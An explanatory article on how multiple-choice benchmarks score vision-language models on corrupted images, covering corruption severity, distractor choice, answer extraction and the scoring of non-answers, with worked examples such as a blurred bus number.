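# Multiple-choice scoring of multimodal models on corrupted images, and the errors the format introduces

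## What does a multiple-choice test of a corrupted image measure?

A vision-language model takes an image and a text, usually a question about the image, and answers in text. Developers build these models into driving systems, medical software and document readers, where images are usually less clean than those in a test set because lenses fog up, cameras shake and phones compress the images they send. Researchers therefore also test the models on damaged copies of ordinary test images. Many of these tests are multiple choice. They give the model a question with a short list of lettered answers and count how often it names the right letter.

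The multiple-choice format makes answers easy to score. It also shows the model the correct answer among the options before it replies, which helps more as corruption removes more information from the image.

### Corruptions and their severity

The method comes from tests of image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the ImageNet-C dataset by applying 15 types of algorithmic corruption to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Gaussian noise imitates a picture taken in low light, defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens, and motion blur imitates a moving camera. Snow, frost and fog represent weather, while pixelation and JPEG compression represent digital processing. Each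 type has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

Nobody designs these corruptions against a particular model. An adversarial image, by contrast, carries a small distortion that someone has computed to fool one classifier, so it probes the worst case. Common corruptions probe the average case. In symbols, Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

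the chance that classifier *f* gives the right category *y* for a corrupted photograph *c(x)*, averaged over the corruptions in the set *C*.

Benchmarks have no common unit for the severity of a corruption. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) presents MLLM-IC, a benchmark with 40 corruption types at five levels. Where a corruption has no natural upper limit, the paper's supplement sets the top level at the strongest setting at which people still recognise the image. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses three levels, the highest strong enough to mislead a human viewer. A right answer at that level is weak evidence that the model got any information from the image. The MLLM-IC rule does not fully avoid this problem, because an image can stay recognisable as a whole and still lose the one detail the question is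 about.

### Two ways to report the loss

Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be a model's accuracy on the undamaged images and $A_{\text{corr}}$ its accuracy on the corrupted ones. Researchers report the difference or the ratio:

$$\text{accuracy drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corr}}, \qquad \text{relative robustness} = \frac{A_{\text{corr}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) mainly uses the drop in percentage points, while *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives both the drop and the ratio. *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022) divides the drop by the clean score and subtracts the result from one, which gives the same ratio. Figures labeled "relative robustness" are not always comparable, because R-Bench uses the term for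 a product of two scores.

Both formulas use the clean score because the raw corrupted score mixes how good a model is with how much corruption lowers its performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the first can improve substantially while the second hardly changes. They scaled errors on corrupted images so that AlexNet, an early neural network, had an error of 100. The later ResNet-50 had an error of 76.7, but its error on clean images had also fallen, from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the amount that corruption added to the error had hardly improved between the two families of networks.

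The drop and the ratio can also conflict. The MLLM-IC supplement gives clean and corrupted accuracy for eleven models on a small version of the benchmark. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures for three of those models.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.6% | 62.7% | 3.9 | 0.941 |
| Otter | 44.9% | 41.6% | 3.3 | 0.927 |
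| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 28.3% | −0.6 | 1.022 |

Otter has the smaller drop and LLaVA-1.5 the better ratio, so which of them is more robust depends on which measure is used. MiniGPT-4 beats them on both measures, probably because it extracts little information from clean images and so loses little when they are corrupted, rather than because it is more robust.

### Why test builders offer options

A classifier's answer is one of 1,000 category numbers, so a computer can check it by comparing it with the correct number, but a vision-language model can answer with any sentence. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions several corruption tests reuse, gives the example of a model that writes "bicycle" when the reference answer is "bike", which exact matching marks wrong. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, a survey of the field's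 first datasets, point out that exact matching also treats all wrong answers alike. It penalizes "dog" as much as "zebra" when the reference is "dogs", and "eagle" as much as "yes" when the reference is "bald eagle".

Researchers tried several ways to score open-ended answers before settling for multiple choice, but these introduced errors too. Wu-Palmer similarity grades two words by how close they are in a tree of meanings. It gives "eagle" 0.96 out of 1 against "bald eagle", which seems fair, but it also gives "black" 0.91 against "white". The VQA Dataset, a large early collection of questions about images, collected ten human answers per question and gave full credit to any answer that at least three annotators had written. Kafle and Kanan calculate that a program that answers "yes" to every yes/no question earns 71% on those questions under this rule. Human graders can cope with any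 wording, but they are slow and expensive, and Liu and colleagues object that a different group of graders may not reproduce the result.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because the scorer only has to compare two letters. Kafle and Kanan say the format "greatly simplifies evaluation" but consider it a poor fit for visual questions unless test builders use it carefully, because it lets a system "peek at the correct answer". The VQA Dataset has the same questions in open and multiple-choice formats, so their survey allows a rough comparison. People scored 83.3% in the open format and 91.5% when they could choose among 18 options. The models with scores in both formats did roughly three to six points better on multiple choice.

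Some of that gain comes from fairer scoring. In the open format, people lost credit for differences in wording, and the options removed that penalty. The totals do not separate this effect from the help that the options provide. The same ambiguity affects any format gap, which is multiple-choice accuracy minus open-ended accuracy on the same questions and images.

### How common the format is

Corruption tests mostly took the multiple-choice format from general benchmarks, often along with the questions. Multiple choice is one of three tasks in R-Bench and accounts for 495 of its 1,485 reference questions; the other tasks ask for a short free answer or a caption. VLM-RobustBench uses only multiple choice. It takes questions from MMBench and from MMMU-Pro, a harder set on academic subjects with ten options per question, and tests them under 133 combinations of corruption and severity. BENCH-C,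 by Sui and colleagues, has 849 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, with 19 corruptions at five levels.

There are also multiple-choice tests that use photographs with real damage. The MLLM-IC supplement announces such a set, with questions in the style of MMBench and a similar benchmark, SEEDBench. *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) introduces another, with 1,153 questions about pictures with real noise, blur, rain, snow or haze. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, wrote the questions and their right and wrong options, and people then checked them.

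Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, and they also make it possible to isolate the effect of the image. Sui and colleagues change only the image and keep the question, the options and their order constant, so that they can trace a change in the answer to the image. This reasoning is sound for showing that an effect exists, but its size is harder to interpret because the options determine how much accuracy the model loses when it can no longer see some details.

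### From the question to the score

For example, a photograph shows a bus with the number 48, and the open question is "What number is on the bus?" After heavy blur, a reader can tell only that the number has two digits and begins with 4, which leaves ten possibilities, from 40 to 49. A reader who must give the number and has no reason to prefer any second digit has a one in ten chance of being right. If the same reader always answers correctly on clean images, then over many photographs of this kind the accuracy drop is 90 points and the relative robustness is 0.1.

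In a multiple-choice test the same photograph goes through a longer process. Saxena and colleagues write it as

$$\hat{y} = g(\mathcal{M}(I,Q)).$$

The model $\mathcal{M}$ receives the image *I* and the text *Q* and produces a response. The answer extractor *g* then turns the response into one option, $\hat{y}$, which counts as correct if it matches the key, the option the test's author marked as right. The full process has six steps, and an error can enter at any of them.

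1. The question may not need the image. Liu and colleagues looked for such questions by giving them to language models without the picture. When more than half of the models answered correctly, a person reviewed the question and removed it if it was unsuitable. The bus question is safe on this count, since nothing in its wording points to 48.

2. The option list may give information away. It contains the key, 48, and some distractors, the wrong options beside it. A reader who can make out the 4 no longer has to produce the second digit and only needs to find an option that fits.

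3. The prompt may force a guess. It joins the question and the options to an instruction, which in VLM-RobustBench reads "Respond with only the letter of the correct option." A model that follows it cannot report that the second digit is unreadable.

4. The output may depend on something other than the content of the options. Some models favour a certain letter, or a certain place in the list, whatever stands there. Others ignore the instruction and write a sentence, or refuse. If no single option can be made out in the text, the output is a non-answer.

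5. Answer extraction may go wrong. A program, sometimes with a second language model to help, reduces the output to one option label, the letter in front of an option. It can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form, or find a letter in a reply that chose none.

6. The score may reward luck. It is one for the key and zero for anything else, whether the model read 48, worked it out from the 4 or picked a letter blindly. Uniform random guessing among *K* options is right with probability 1/*K*, the chance level, which is 25% for a question with four options.

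The final accuracy is how often this whole process produces the right letter, and reading the image is only one way to produce it. In the blurred bus example, the image alone lets a reader answer the open question correctly one time in ten. If a reader with the same two facts does better on the multiple-choice version, the improvement comes from the format. Its size depends first of all on which wrong numbers are listed with 48.

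## How is an open visual question turned into a list of options?

To convert an open question into a multiple-choice one, a test builder keeps the question and takes its reference answer as the key. The builder then has to find distractors, check that none of them is also correct, and decide on the number and order of the options. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, put the task in symbols. Given an image $v$, a question $q$ and the correct answer $a$, they look for distractors $c_1,\dots,c_N$ that complete the option set

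$$\mathcal{C}=\{a,c_1,\dots,c_N\},$$

in which $a$ must be the only correct answer to $q$ about $v$.

Reusing the reference answer as the correct option is simple, but any mistake in that answer carries over to the new question. Annotators checked the questions that Zhang and colleagues had converted, and 59% of the errors they found came from the original answers, not the new distractors.

Distractors, the wrong options, take more work because test builders must choose them carefully so that nobody can deduce the answer from the options alone, as Kafle and Kanan warned in 2016. One question in the converted set asks who wrote a certain book and offers John D. Smith, Michael A. Johnson, Emily J. Brown and Ruth E. McCall BS MT(ASCP). Only the last looks copied from a book cover, so a model could pick it without the image.

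Older programs searched for distractors in text. *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, a survey by Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues (2024), describes some that picked words with the same grammatical type as the key and a similar frequency. Others searched databases of related concepts or compared word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. For the question "What eye part allows light to enter?", iris, retina and eyelid are good distractors for pupil, and a program can find them without an image. A visual question needs distractors that also fit the picture, and word similarity is a poor guide to that.

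Experts can write the options. For *PathOPEN* (2026), a set of questions about tissue images, pathologists wrote a key and four distractors per question, with instructions to make the distractors differ only subtly from the key. Zhang and colleagues chose three distractors because four options is the most common format and, they argue, limits the effect of models' bias toward certain options. A longer list lowers the score expected from guessing, but unless the extra options could pass for the key, it doesn't make the question harder for someone who can see the image.

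### AutoConverter, agent by agent

The program that Zhang and colleagues built is AutoConverter. It runs GPT-4o in several roles, or agents, each with its own prompt.

Five proposers write the first distractors, each imitating one kind of human error. Four of these are confusing related concepts, misreading the picture, reasoning badly and mishandling numbers. The fifth is "question bias", for which the proposer writes answers that look right to somebody who has read only the question. The prompt for visual errors lists mistakes such as confusing colours, misjudging scale and overlooking a detail. Every distractor comes with a short explanation of why a person might choose it.

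A reviewer comments on each distractor, suggesting how to make weak ones more tempting and pointing out any that are too close to the correct answer. The proposers revise or remove distractors based on these comments, and a selector picks the three hardest that remain.

An evaluator then rates the question from 1 (several options may be correct) to 5 (clearly only one option is correct). If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the problematic distractors and the evaluator rates the question again, for up to three rounds. The evaluator is instructed to accept the reference answer as correct, so this check cannot catch a wrong one.

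A geometry problem from MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with figures, shows what the proposers add. AB is the diameter of a circle, AC is 8 inches, BC is 15 inches, and the correct answer is the radius, 8.5 inches. AutoConverter's distractors are 23, the sum of 8 and 15; 17, the diameter; and 9.5, half of 17 with an arithmetic error. GPT-4o, when simply asked for three distractors, gave 7.5, 12 and 10, and at least the last two match no obvious mistake.

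Zhang and colleagues used this program to make VMCBench, a benchmark drawn from 20 existing datasets. Twelve of these had open questions. The other eight already had options, and AutoConverter wrote new distractors for them. The team sampled up to 500 questions per dataset, 9,450 in all. Six doctoral students checked every question rated below 5 and 1,101 of those rated 5, a total of 2,400. They accepted 51% of the questions rated 1 or 2, 63% of those rated 3, 84% of those rated 4 and 95% of those rated 5. The team deleted the rejected questions, which left 9,018. About 7,000 questions rated 5 were never checked, and if 5% of these are also faulty, roughly 350 faulty questions remain in the benchmark.

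To measure difficulty, the team replaced the human-written distractors in existing multiple-choice questions and gave both versions to the same models. On MMMU, a set of exam and textbook questions, four small models averaged 41.8% with the human distractors, 40.7% with AutoConverter's and 46.0% with those from the one-sentence prompt. AutoConverter's distractors were therefore roughly as hard as the human ones on average, though LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL did slightly better with AutoConverter's.

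But low accuracy does not prove that the distractors are good. When the team switched off the evaluator and refiner, average accuracy fell further, to 37.8%, but the average correctness rating also fell, from 4.69 to 4.28. Part of the extra difficulty probably came from questions with a second defensible answer, which a model could choose and be marked wrong.

### Do converted questions rank models as open questions do?

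Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models rank in the same order when the format changes. They used three sets of open questions: VQAv2, a general collection; OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge; and VizWiz, questions blind people asked about their own photographs. GPT-4o graded the open answers, and the researchers treated the resulting ranking as the true one, which is reasonable because GPT-4o's agreement with human graders on VQAv2 was 0.95. They then ranked the models by multiple-choice accuracy and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

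| Scoring method compared with GPT-4o's ranking | VQAv2 | OKVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Open answers, word matching | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Word matching is a very poor way to score open answers. On VQAv2 it gave GPT-4o 32%, while human correction of the same answers gave 88%. The comparison shows that converting questions to multiple choice works better than a poor scoring method. How closely it matches a good one depends on the dataset, and at 0.71 some models must have changed rank.

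Rankings hardly depended on which model wrote the distractors. Questions from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced rankings with an average correlation of 0.90. The order of the options also had little effect on overall accuracy. In each of two random reshuffles, all six models tested scored within half a point of their original results, although gains on some questions may have cancelled out losses on others.

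These results are less useful for corruption tests than they look, because a ranking contains no information about the size of a score. If conversion added 20 points to every model's score, the correlation would still be 1. The researchers also scored each image only as they found it, so their data don't include measurements of how much corruption lowers accuracy. VizWiz comes closest to a corruption test, because many of its photographs are blurred or badly framed, but the 0.97 correlation covers the good and bad photographs together.

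### How weak distractors raise the score

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of distractors matters when everything else stays the same. They took one photograph from each of 625 ImageNet categories and asked vision-language models to name the main object. The option scored as correct was the photograph's ImageNet label, and the researchers used different methods to choose the three distractors from the other category names.

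In the easiest lists, the wrong options were random. For harder lists, the researchers used BERT, a language model that represents words as vectors, to find names close to the correct answer. For the hardest, they chose the categories that EVA-02, a conventional image classifier, most often confuses with the correct one. They also ran a version in which the model chose from all 1,000 categories.

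| Model | Random | Similar names | Classifier's confusions | All 999 other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 42.6% |

With random distractors, all four models score nearly perfectly, so their scores don't show which is best. With the classifier's confusions as distractors, they lose 9 to 19 points and their scores spread out. This contradicts an earlier report that harder distractors lowered scores by only 2.3 points, which Kisel and colleagues note came from a single run without confidence intervals. The last column also reflects another effect, because models given a long list sometimes name something that is not on it, which counts as wrong. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 168 of the 625 photographs.

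Random distractors are weak because image recognition tends to fail by confusing similar categories. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) reports on a small neural network that sorted photographs into ten broad groups with 96.5% accuracy. When it had to choose among the 253 narrower categories inside those groups, its accuracy was 71.2%. It mistook a bird for a car 0.08% of the time. Three categories drawn at random from 1,000 will rarely include one that closely resembles the correct answer, so a rough impression of the object is usually enough to answer the question.

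Things with similar names do not always look alike. For "computer keyboard", BERT returns "typewriter keyboard" and "laptop computer", which are hard to rule out. But for "lens cap" it returns "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which Kisel and colleagues consider no harder to rule out than random choices.

Their data also show that a model can score well without recognising what is in the picture. Annotators had relabelled these 625 photographs and judged the original ImageNet label wrong for 88 of them. With random distractors, GPT-4o still scored 99.6% against the original labels. That leaves only two or three misses, so it must have picked at least 85 of the 88 labels judged wrong. For one photograph in the larger relabelled set, the annotators replaced "espresso" with "coffee mug" and "goblet". Next to three random categories, "espresso" would still be the best option. Some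 of the annotators' corrections may be wrong themselves, but it is hard to explain why GPT-4o picked so many of the rejected labels unless it was choosing the option that fit least badly.

### How much detail has to survive

Kisel and colleagues used undamaged photographs. On a corrupted image the distractors matter in a further way, because they determine which details a reader still needs. The blurred bus, whose reader can make out only two digits and a leading 4, makes this easy to calculate. Suppose that $m$ of the listed options fit what the reader can see, counting the key. If the reader has no reason to prefer one of them,

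$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{m}.$$

Three option lists for the same blurred photograph then give three different results.

| Options | Still possible after the blur | Accuracy | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 17, 152, 6 | 48 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 48, 43, 152, 6 | 48, 43 | 50% | 50 | 0.50 |
| 48, 43, 46, 40 | all four | 25% | 75 | 0.25 |
| None (open question) | 40 to 49 | 10% | 90 | 0.10 |

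The first list makes the reader seem unaffected by blur. The number 17 starts with the wrong digit, 152 is too long and 6 is too short, so the reader can be certain of 48 without seeing the missing digit. In the second list, 43 also fits what is visible, so the reader has to guess between 43 and 48. In the third, the reader can't rule out any option from what is still visible.

The hardest distractors are not always the best choice. A second reader, who sees nothing and guesses, scores 25% on every list. On the first list, this reader scores 75 points below the one who correctly made out a 4, but on the third list the two score the same. Close distractors show that fine detail has been lost but not that coarse information remains, while distant distractors show the remaining information but not the loss.

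The lists also change the shape of the curve of accuracy against severity, enough that one reader's two curves might seem to come from different models. Suppose that increasing blur first hides the second digit, then the first digit, and finally the length of the number. With the options 48, 43, 46 and 40, the reader's accuracy falls to 25% once the second digit is hidden and stays there as the blur increases. With 48, 17, 152 and 6, it stays at 100% when the second digit is hidden and drops only later.

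Real benchmarks mix both kinds of list. In VMCBench, one question asks what number an image shows and offers 21, 25, 22 and 20, much like the hardest bus list. Another asks for the colour of a sweet and offers yellow, blue, green and red, so a reader could answer it through heavy blur. The average accuracy at a given severity therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains. If a model loses 5 points on one benchmark and 20 on another under the same blur, the options alone might explain the difference.

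### Distractors that only the clean image rules out

A distractor can also pass every check on the original image but no longer be clearly wrong once the image is corrupted. AutoConverter's evaluator checks whether any option besides the key could be correct. Given a sharp photograph of the bus, it would correctly find that 43 is wrong because the number is legibly 48. Researchers who then blur the photograph usually keep the same options, even though 43 now fits the picture as well as 48 does. In the notation above, $a$ is the only correct answer to $q$ about the original $v$, but nobody has checked whether $v$ still rules out the distractors after corruption.

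This resembles the questions with two defensible answers that the evaluator and refiner are meant to remove. But the bus has only one number, so 48 is still correct even when the image doesn't show whether it is 48 or 43. A defender of the usual practice could argue that the model should lose points because it can no longer tell the two numbers apart, which is exactly what a robustness test should measure.

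That argument justifies the drop in the average score, but not reading much into differences between models at that severity. Once the image no longer separates 48 from 43, whether a model gets the point depends on luck or on a preference unrelated to the image. The score also counts 43 and 152 as equally wrong, although a model that picks 43, unlike one that picks 152, has used what was left in the image.

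One remedy is to have people look at each corrupted image and mark which options they can rule out, which would give an estimate of $m$ for every question at every severity. Researchers could then report the questions with $m=1$ separately. The multiple-choice set by Qiu and colleagues instead uses real damaged photographs, which have no clean version, so the options have to be written from the damaged ones. That helps to keep the options answerable, but such questions tend to be about whatever is still visible, so they test little of what the damage removed.

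### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to vary distractor similarity and corruption severity together on the same questions. Sui and colleagues vary severity but keep one fixed list of options per question. They find that blur does the most damage to answers that were correct on the clean image, and attribute this to the loss of fine detail and contours. This fits the bus example, but because the options are fixed, we cannot tell from their data how much of the damage depends on the distractors. Kisel and colleagues vary the distractors, but only on clean photographs.

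The nearest evidence comes from work on fine-grained recognition, the task of telling apart similar categories such as bird species. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2025), every model's accuracy fell as the categories became narrower. An expanded version of that work by Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) adds that perturbing the image features, the numbers a model converts a picture into, harms models more in fine-grained tasks than in generic ones. We would expect this if choosing between close alternatives requires more visual detail to survive. But the tasks also differ in their images and questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing the same photograph with a harder list of options.

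The missing experiment could use existing images, because the photographs that Kisel and colleagues used come from the ImageNet validation set and ImageNet-C already contains corrupted versions of them. Researchers could run the random, similar-name and confusion-based lists at all five severity levels and see whether the three accuracy curves separate as the bus example predicts. They would probably also need a fourth list, based on confusions on corrupted images. EVA-02's confusions on clean photographs show which categories look alike when the picture is sharp, and blur may make other pairs hard to tell apart.

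## How is a letter read from the output, and what is scored when there is none?

A model asked about the blurred bus, with the options 48, 43, 152 and 6, might reply "A", "The answer is 48", "It could be 43 or 48" or "The image is too blurry to tell". A program can get an option label by searching the reply for a letter, asking a language model which option the reply means, or ignoring the text and comparing the probabilities the tested model assigns to A, B, C and D. Both the choice of method and the rule for scoring replies that contain no answer can change a model's score by many points.

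### Searching the text for a letter

The method that needs the least computation looks for fixed patterns. In *STEMBIND*, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tell models to put their final choice between two answer tags. Their program looks there first and, if the tags are missing, accepts a letter only when the reply contains a single unambiguous one. In *AgentVQA*, a set of 1,000 questions about tasks such as web navigation and robotics, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) first check whether the whole output is one letter and then look for phrases like "Option A". They occasionally adapt these patterns to the way a particular model writes its answers, which recovers more answers but means that not all models' outputs go through the same program.

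Strict patterns miss replies such as "forty-eight", and loose ones mistake stray letters for answers. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents VIA-Bench, a test with optical illusions and pictures of oddities such as six-fingered hands, and prints its full list of patterns. One of them accepts any letter from A to D that stands alone anywhere in the text, so "A bus is visible, but its number is too blurred to read" counts as choosing option A. English descriptions of pictures often begin with "A", so this mistake would favour that option. It would probably happen more often on damaged images, because a model that can't make out the answer may describe the picture instead of choosing a letter.

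The same pattern comes earlier in the list than the patterns for phrases like "the answer is B". If the program tries the patterns in order and keeps the first match, it extracts A from "Option A is tempting, but the answer is B".

### Asking a language model what the reply meant

In MMBench, Liu and colleagues first use pattern matching to look for an option label in the output. If that fails, they give GPT-4 the question, the options and the output, and ask for the letter of the most similar option. GPT-4 should return "Z" if every option differs significantly in meaning from the output. In the prompt's examples, the options are teddy bear, rabbit, cat and dog, so "a cute teddy bear" becomes A and "Spider" becomes Z. Z is never the correct answer, so outputs given a Z are scored as wrong.

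The figures are for models from 2023 and early 2024, many of which were bad at following the format. The table gives single-pass accuracy on the public part of MMBench. The last column is the accuracy from matching alone plus the reported gain from using GPT-4.

| Model | Outputs with a matched letter | Accuracy, matching alone | Accuracy, matching and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM | 64.8% | 39.9% | 63.1% |
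| Qwen-VL-Plus | 77.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4V | 91.8% | 81.5% | 85.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 97.5% | 81.8% | 82.6% |

When GPT-4 was added as an extractor to what had been matching alone, VisualGLM's score rose 23 points on the same answers, and GPT-4V went from slightly behind Gemini Pro Vision to 2.5 points ahead. For several other models, including the LLaVA series, matching succeeded more than 99% of the time, so the extractor was rarely needed. One of these, OpenFlamingo v2, was among the worst models on the benchmark, which shows that a model can follow the format very well and still understand little of the image.

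The table also gives a rough idea of how many unmatched outputs contained a correct answer. Assuming that matching alone counted these outputs as wrong, GPT-4 found a correct answer in about two thirds of VisualGLM's but in fewer than half of GPT-4V's. VisualGLM often seems to have given the right answer in the wrong form. Liu and colleagues report that matching failed for GPT-4V when it refused or was unable to answer, used different words from the option, or named several letters. Of these, only a reply in different words reliably contains an answer that an extractor can recover.

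To check the extractor, volunteers read about 420 outputs on which matching had failed and chose the option themselves. GPT-4's choices matched theirs in 91.5% of cases, compared with about 85% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen-Max and 87% for InternLM2-7B, a small open model. These differences hardly affected the final scores. Changing the extractor changed VisualGLM's score by about 1.4 points and those of the best commercial models by at most 0.3.

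That is reassuring for clean images, where few outputs reach the extractor. Matching could not handle 8.2% of GPT-4V's outputs, and an 8.5% disagreement rate on those affects about 0.7% of all answers. If heavy corruption raised the share of such outputs to 40%, the same disagreement rate would affect 3.4% of all answers.

The rate could also get worse, because vague replies are harder to match than correct answers worded differently. Suppose the options for the bus are 48, 17, 152 and 6, and the model writes "a two-digit number starting with 4". Only 48 fits. Under the MMBench prompt, GPT-4 is supposed to choose the most similar option, which favors 48, but also to match only literal meaning and infer nothing, which favors Z. Two careful people could disagree about this reply, and blurred images would produce more replies like it.

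### One toolkit, two methods

*VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source toolkit that runs more than 80 benchmarks and uses a similar two-step procedure. The toolkit compares the reply with the option labels and texts, and if neither matches exactly, it uses a language model to pick the option closest in meaning.

This second step is optional. According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, the toolkit uses a language model only if the user has set up an API key, a password for a commercial model service. Otherwise it searches the output for letters. Two teams running the toolkit on the same model could therefore get scores from different columns of the table above, a difference of 15 points for Qwen-VL-Plus. Users can also install a small local model as the extractor, but the documentation warns that the evaluation may fail if that model follows instructions poorly.

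Other benchmarks depend on the toolkit. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used it for all the open-source models they evaluated in *VISTA-Bench*, which tests whether models can read questions printed as images. Readers of such results need to know both the toolkit and which extractor was active.

The problem persists with newer models. Hou and colleagues scored every model on VIA-Bench twice, once with their patterns and once with GPT-4.1-mini as a judge that reads the reply and returns a letter. The two scores are nearly identical for many models but far apart for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the test. On illusions of motion, it scored 69.87% with patterns and 99.36% with the judge. Its average accuracy over all six categories is about 64.8% with patterns and 73.7% with the judge, and the published figure of 69.23% is the mean of the two.

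Pattern matching can also give a higher score than the judge. On colour illusions, a version of InternVL3.5 that reasons at length before answering scored 33.13% with patterns and 20.70% with the judge. This may be because the reasoning sometimes runs past the length limit before the model chooses an answer, as Hou and colleagues show in an example. A pattern can still match a letter mentioned in the reasoning, while a judge may conclude that the model chose nothing.

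The judge's prompt contains the model's reply but not the question or the options, so if the reply is just "25", the judge cannot match it to a letter. MMBench's GPT-4 prompt avoids this problem by including the options.

### Comparing the probabilities of the letters

A scorer can also do without the written reply. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and before each token they compute a probability for everything they could write next. The scorer looks up the probabilities of the option labels at the point where the answer should begin and takes the largest:

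$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{k} P(\ell_k \mid I,Q),$$

where $\ell_k$ is the label of option $k$ and, as before, *I* is the image and *Q* the text. The result can still depend on the tokens used as labels and the format of the prompt, but nobody has to interpret a sentence.

This method always produces a letter, which can hide a model's refusal to answer a question about a corrupted image. Suppose that, given the blurred bus, a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "The", as the start of "The image is too blurry", and 0.04 to A, 0.03 to B, 0.02 to C and 0.01 to D. The scorer records A, the most probable of the four letters. If the key is A, the model gets a point for a question it would almost certainly have declined to answer.

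A scorer could save the total probability of the four letters, 0.10 in this example, beside the answer. If that total fell from near 1 on clean images to 0.10 on blurred ones, researchers would know that the letters no longer represent what the model would say.

The method also needs access to the probabilities, which not every commercial service provides, and is poorly suited to models that write out long reasoning before choosing. Duan and colleagues score the written output for every model and benchmark because this is closer to how people use the models.

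### Rules for replies without an answer

Current benchmarks differ in how they score replies in which they find no choice.

He and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it is missing, malformed or names several letters. MMBench treats Z the same way. The rule is simple and hard to exploit, since a model can't raise its score by not answering. But it can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the image. In STEMBIND, some outputs reached the 32,768-token limit, including up to 5.4% of one model's outputs when it reasoned at length. The researchers recalculated their comparison of short and long reasoning without these outputs, which is a good way to test whether a conclusion depends on the rule, and the change went in the same direction.

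When an output contains no readable answer, Gupta and colleagues skip the question and mark it as unevaluated. The score is then the model's accuracy on the questions it answered readably. But the skipped questions may differ between models, and a model whose hard questions are skipped is scored on an easier set than the others. The rule seems to have had little effect on the published AgentVQA scores. The benchmark has 200 questions in each of five areas, and every published score for an area is a multiple of half a percentage point, as it would be if all 200 questions were counted. Either the models almost always gave a readable answer or the skipped questions stayed in the total.

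A scorer can also replace each non-answer with a random letter. Suppose two models each answer 400 of 1,000 damaged images correctly and get no useful information from the other 600. One guesses among four options and gets about 150 of the 600 right, for a total of about 55%. The other declines to answer all 600. It scores 40% if non-answers count as wrong, about 55% if they are replaced with random letters, and 100% if they are left out. Only random replacement gives about the same score to these two models, which are equally capable on these images, but it also gives credit for answers the second model never gave.

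### Where "I'm not sure" becomes D

The judge prompt in VIA-Bench allows only the letters A, B, C and D, and its examples convert "I'm not sure" and "Cannot determine" to D. Whether this is harmless depends on the text of option D.

Every question in VIA-Bench includes a "Not Sure" option that is never correct. In two examples that Hou and colleagues print, one about a number hidden in coloured dots and one about an odd teddy bear in a grid, "Not Sure" is option D. If it were option D in every question, the judge's scoring would make sense, because a model that said it wasn't sure would be given that option and marked wrong.

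However, the researchers also say that they randomised the order of the options. If the shuffling included "Not Sure", then D is sometimes the correct answer, and a model can earn a point by answering that it doesn't know. Random guessing scores 29.13% on average in VIA-Bench, more than the 25% expected with four options, so some questions must have fewer. Those questions may have no option D, in which case a D would be wrong.

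A safer prompt would give the judge a separate symbol for non-answers, as MMBench does with Z. The scorer could then count them before deciding how much credit they get.

### The same 1,000 answers under each rule

Take 1,000 answers to four-option questions about severely corrupted images. In 400 the model names the correct letter, in 400 it names a wrong one, and 200 are non-answers. If $c$ is the share of correct letters, $n$ the share of non-answers and $K$ the number of options, the score is

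$$c \quad\text{(wrong)},\qquad c+\frac{n}{K}\quad\text{(random letter)},\qquad \frac{c}{1-n}\quad\text{(left out)}.$$

Here $c$ is 0.4 and $n$ is 0.2. Counting non-answers as wrong gives 40%. Replacing them with random letters adds about 50 correct answers by chance and gives 45%. Excluding them leaves 400 correct answers out of 800, or 50%.

If the scorer records every non-answer as D, the accuracy depends on how often D is the correct answer to those 200 questions. It is 40% if D is never correct, about 45% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, and 60% if D is always correct.

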